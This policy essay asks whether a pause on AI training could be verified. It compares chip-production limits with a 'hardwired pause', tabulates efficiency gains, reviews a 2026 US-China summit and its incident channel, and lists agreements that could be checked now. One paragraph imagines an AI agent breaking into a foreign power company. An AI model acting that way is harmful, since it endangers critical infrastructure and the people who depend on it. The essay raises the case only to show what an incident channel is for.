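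MIRI's draft would let the coalition limit the yearly production of AI chips. The hardwired pause deals with the problem more directly, because new chips wouldn't add to a country's ability to train. It would also lengthen the breakout time, which is the time a state that openly abandoned the agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. Under the hardwired pause, that state would have to restart production of training-capable chips, while under MIRI's draft it would still have large numbers of them in its data centres.

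Under either plan, algorithms can keep improving if there is no ban or once researchers have found ways around one. The table shows how many chips could later do the equivalent of a training run that needs 100,000 chips today, in the same amount of time.

| Years into the pause | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 11,100 | about 2,800 |
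| 4 | about 1,200 | about 77 |
| 6 | about 140 | about 2 |
| 10 | fewer than 2 | fewer than 1 |

A run ten times as large would need ten times as many chips, but at the threefold rate that delays the problem by only about two years. A pause would probably slow these rates, and the claim that a hardwired pause could last ten years depends heavily on how much it would slow them. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause's length depends on gains in training efficiency.

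The post *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces Koopmanschap and Barten's study of hidden chips, suggests that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size at which training runs are too small for governments to control. In the left-hand column, the site shrinks to about 1,000 chips a little after the fourth year. The study found that a site of that size is hard to spot.

### The summit and the incident channel

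The diplomacy of autumn 2026 dealt with much smaller matters. After Trump met Xi in September, the White House released a list of what they had agreed, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. By the White House's account, there were two measures on AI:

- a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November;
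- a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

The name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so it doesn't mean the two governments agreed to discuss AI far more capable than people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. Berkowitz noted it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The terms he reports don't limit AI development or mention verification.

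Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, as his government had since 2025. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. This principle, like other rules on autonomous weapons, would be very hard to verify.

An incident channel can be useful without inspectors. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick explanation might keep the victim's government from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the explanation would be unverified, and a government that had ordered the attack could use the channel to deny it. Investigators could check parts of the explanation against the power company's records, but would need logs from the laboratory the agent came from to confirm the rest.

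### Reasons to expect no treaty

Arms-control negotiators interviewed by the firm Gladstone AI expect no treaty, and their experience with such talks gives their view weight. The autumn's results are consistent with that view, since even a summit devoted partly to AI produced only a dialogue and a telephone line.

Some people who favour restraint share these doubts. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though less so about domestic ones. It adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, but that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that fear alone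 may not be enough to secure an international agreement.

Supporters of a pause also have to explain how it would survive changes of government. *AI breakout time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as its model and attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures largely unrelated to its design. That may be right, but a ten-year pause would have to withstand similar pressures through at least two American presidential elections.

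The hardwired pause avoids part of this argument by assuming that both governments already want to stop, provided each can confirm that the other has. If so, better verification could lead them both to stop. But if either government thinks it can win the race, or doesn't believe the danger is serious, proof that the other has stopped may make racing more attractive.

### What the two governments could check now

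Present tools could support some agreements more modest than either design:

| Possible agreement | What the other side could check with present tools |
|---|---|
| Declare all data centres above about 10 megawatts | Most of it, from satellite images and purchase records, though a carefully hidden site might escape |
| Keep particular declared chips switched off for a set time | Nearly all of it, with inspectors, seals and power meters at the site |
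| Count the deliveries of advanced lithography machines | Most of it, with the suppliers' cooperation |
| Announce large training runs in advance | That a large site exists and is busy, but not reliably that it is training a model |
| Shift a fixed share of computing from training to inference | Little without access to the chips, and disguised training might escape even then |
| Cap training at 10^24 FLOP | Not reliably, because too few hidden chips are enough to break it |
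| Stop automated AI research | Very little |

The first three could begin before the technical prototypes are ready. Declaring large data centres looks like the best place to start, because each government probably knows where most of the other's are, so declaring them would reveal little. It would also let each side check how good its own monitoring is. If American analysts found a large Chinese site missing from the list, they could ask about it through the new dialogue, and China could do the same.

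Switching chips off would slow development immediately, but only on the chips that inspectors can see. It would also be expensive, so governments are more likely to accept it for a few weeks after a serious incident than for years. Even a short shutdown would require letting inspectors in, which neither government had offered in the terms announced in September.

Daley had also considered an agreement to announce training runs without capping them, which would come closer to what the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked for. The two governments could adopt it now if they were willing to treat early declarations partly as a test and compare them with power readings from a few sites both had agreed to monitor. They would have to accept that some training might go unreported.
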